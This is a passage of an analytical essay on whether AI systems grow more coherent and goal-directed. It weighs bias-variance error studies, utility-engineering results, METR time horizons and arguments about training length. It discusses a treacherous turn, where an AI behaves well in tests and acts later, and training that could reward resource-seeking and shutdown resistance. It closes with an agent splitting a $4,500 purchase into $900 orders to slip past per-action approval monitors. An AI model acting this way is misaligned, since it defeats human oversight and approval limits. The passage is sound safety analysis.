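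A treacherous turn is harder to detect with this measurement. RobertM thought the paper had assumed away AI that deliberately deceives its overseers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would keep causing the same unintended outcome. That is true once the AI acts on its aim, but if it behaves well during the test, its only errors there will be ordinary slips, which may vary from run to run. A high score is therefore some evidence against an AI that is already openly pursuing a wrong goal, but hardly any against one that is waiting to do so.

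The measure does bear on goal misgeneralisation. A commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, made a very consistent mistake. If capable systems usually failed in that way, bias should dominate their errors. It did not, which is modest evidence that the models of 2025 more often erred inconsistently than competently pursued a different goal. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the training goal matched the intended one. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it taught GPT-2 to summarise by copying.

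The study also contains a theoretical argument against Grace's trend. Of all the ways a complicated system could develop over time, only a tiny share steadily optimise one fixed goal. RobertM replied that systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share of possible systems, yet language models write it because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that developers have to work for every useful property, but said that they are working to reduce errors in general and nobody is working to make the remaining errors more consistent.

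Developers may make agents more coherent without intending to. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers left the bias unchanged and divided the variance by the number of answers. If bias² is 1 and variance is 3, variance causes 75% of the error. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 3/8, which is about 27% of the remaining error. An agent cannot send an email eight times and average the results, but it can draft eight emails and compare them before sending one. Developers have good reason to add checks of this kind to agents that do long jobs, so a complete agent may be more coherent than the model inside it.

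### Preferences that fit together

Errors are only one place to look for coherence. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied which outcomes language models prefer, and fitted their choices with a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

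where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If A has an average utility of 1 and B of 0, and each has σ² = 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose A about 84% of the time. The spread allows for wavering between close alternatives. Circular preferences like the pizza diner's would fit badly whatever the numbers.

Utility functions matched the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they become more capable. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, contrasts this conclusion with the common view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training text.

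The finding supports the expectation that preferences become more orderly with scale, but it does not show where the order comes from. A model that predicts text better than GPT-2 did also writes more consistent characters, and the helpful assistant that answers the questions is one of those characters. The answers may therefore fit a utility function because the character's opinions do.

An agent could also give consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers without acting to bring them about. Brown and Young's maze networks had fairly consistent preferences too, and nobody would call them schemers. A stronger test would give a language model agent the means to bring about the outcomes it says it prefers, when doing so would interfere with its assigned task, and check whether it does so under different instructions.

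The result about preferences is compatible with the one about errors. Language models may become more consistent in their stated preferences while their failures on long tasks remain erratic, just as a person can have firm opinions about where to go on holiday and still make a different mistake each time they fill in a long visa form.

### Longer tasks and lasting goals

One commenter found the idea of growing incoherence absurd because the industry was competing to make AI that could stay on task for longer. The usual measure of this ability is a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and many hours by November 2026.

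If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of making one would be 50% per hour with a one-hour horizon and about 7% with a ten-hour horizon. An agent that fails this rarely must either make few mistakes or correct most of them. It has to remember what the task requires and return to it after setbacks, which AlphaStar often failed to do within a single match. METR's result is therefore strong evidence that AI systems have become more coherent while working on a task.

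METR's results are compatible with the findings about variance from Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model's error on a set of long tasks consists of 40 points of bias² and 40 of variance, and its successor's error consists of 5 points of bias² and 15 of variance. Total error has fallen from 80 to 20, so the successor can finish much longer tasks, but the share due to variance has risen from 50% to 75%. METR measured how much a model can do before it fails, while Hägele and colleagues measured how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

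The length of a task is also a poor guide to how long a goal lasts. A builder may spend two years on a house and lose all interest in it once the owners move in. A bank clerk who steals a cent from every transaction needs only a second each time, but may continue the scheme for decades. An agent that completes one of METR's tasks has, like the builder, kept to an assigned aim for the length of the job, but its success doesn't show whether the aim lasts any longer. OpenAI Five's decoders could predict more as the system's training went on, but every prediction concerned the match in progress, so this growth doesn't show whether the system had goals that lasted beyond a match.

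Shah relied on this difference in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He said developers might accidentally train AI to be deceptive, but they were running reinforcement learning "over a week at most", not over year-long tasks. He thought the natural prediction was that "models learn to grab short-term reward", not that they develop ambitious long-term goals. By then he expected powerful AI to be more goal-directed than he had in 2018, so he based his reassurance on the short time horizon of training and no longer on doubts about goals in general.

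A week is still a long time for an AI agent, over 200 times the length of a typical Dota 2 match. An agent that secures extra computing power on Monday can use it until Friday, and one shut down on Tuesday gets no reward for the rest of the week. Training over a week could therefore reward both resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown, even if the agent has no goal that outlasts the week. It would not directly reward patience on the scale of Bostrom's story, such as behaving well for a year to gain power afterwards.

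Training a system in short episodes does not guarantee that it will have short-term aims. "Make the project succeed" and "make the project succeed by Friday" earn the same reward if every training episode ends on Friday, just as "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" did in CoinRun. Shah's prediction assumes that training usually produces the shorter aim. This is plausible because training gives no extra reward for the longer one, but a system could still learn a goal with no deadline. How developers choose which systems to keep can also favour longer-term behaviour, as it did for some of the single-parameter agents that Krueger and colleagues trained.

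OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models that may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. A reader comparing this with Shah's remark wondered whether OpenAI was now training over periods longer than a week, and whether that would change his prediction. The description does not show that OpenAI was doing so, since a model can work for longer in use than in any training episode. But if developers began to reward results over months, Shah's argument would be much weaker.

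OpenAI was concerned that safety controls usually check one action at a time, which no longer reveals what a long-running model is trying to do. For example, a purchasing agent might need human approval for anything over $1,000. To get equipment costing $4,500, it could place five $900 orders over three days. Each order is within the rules, so a monitor that checks them separately would have no grounds to flag any of them. The agent needs no goal beyond getting the equipment, and it may have no goal at all once the equipment arrives.
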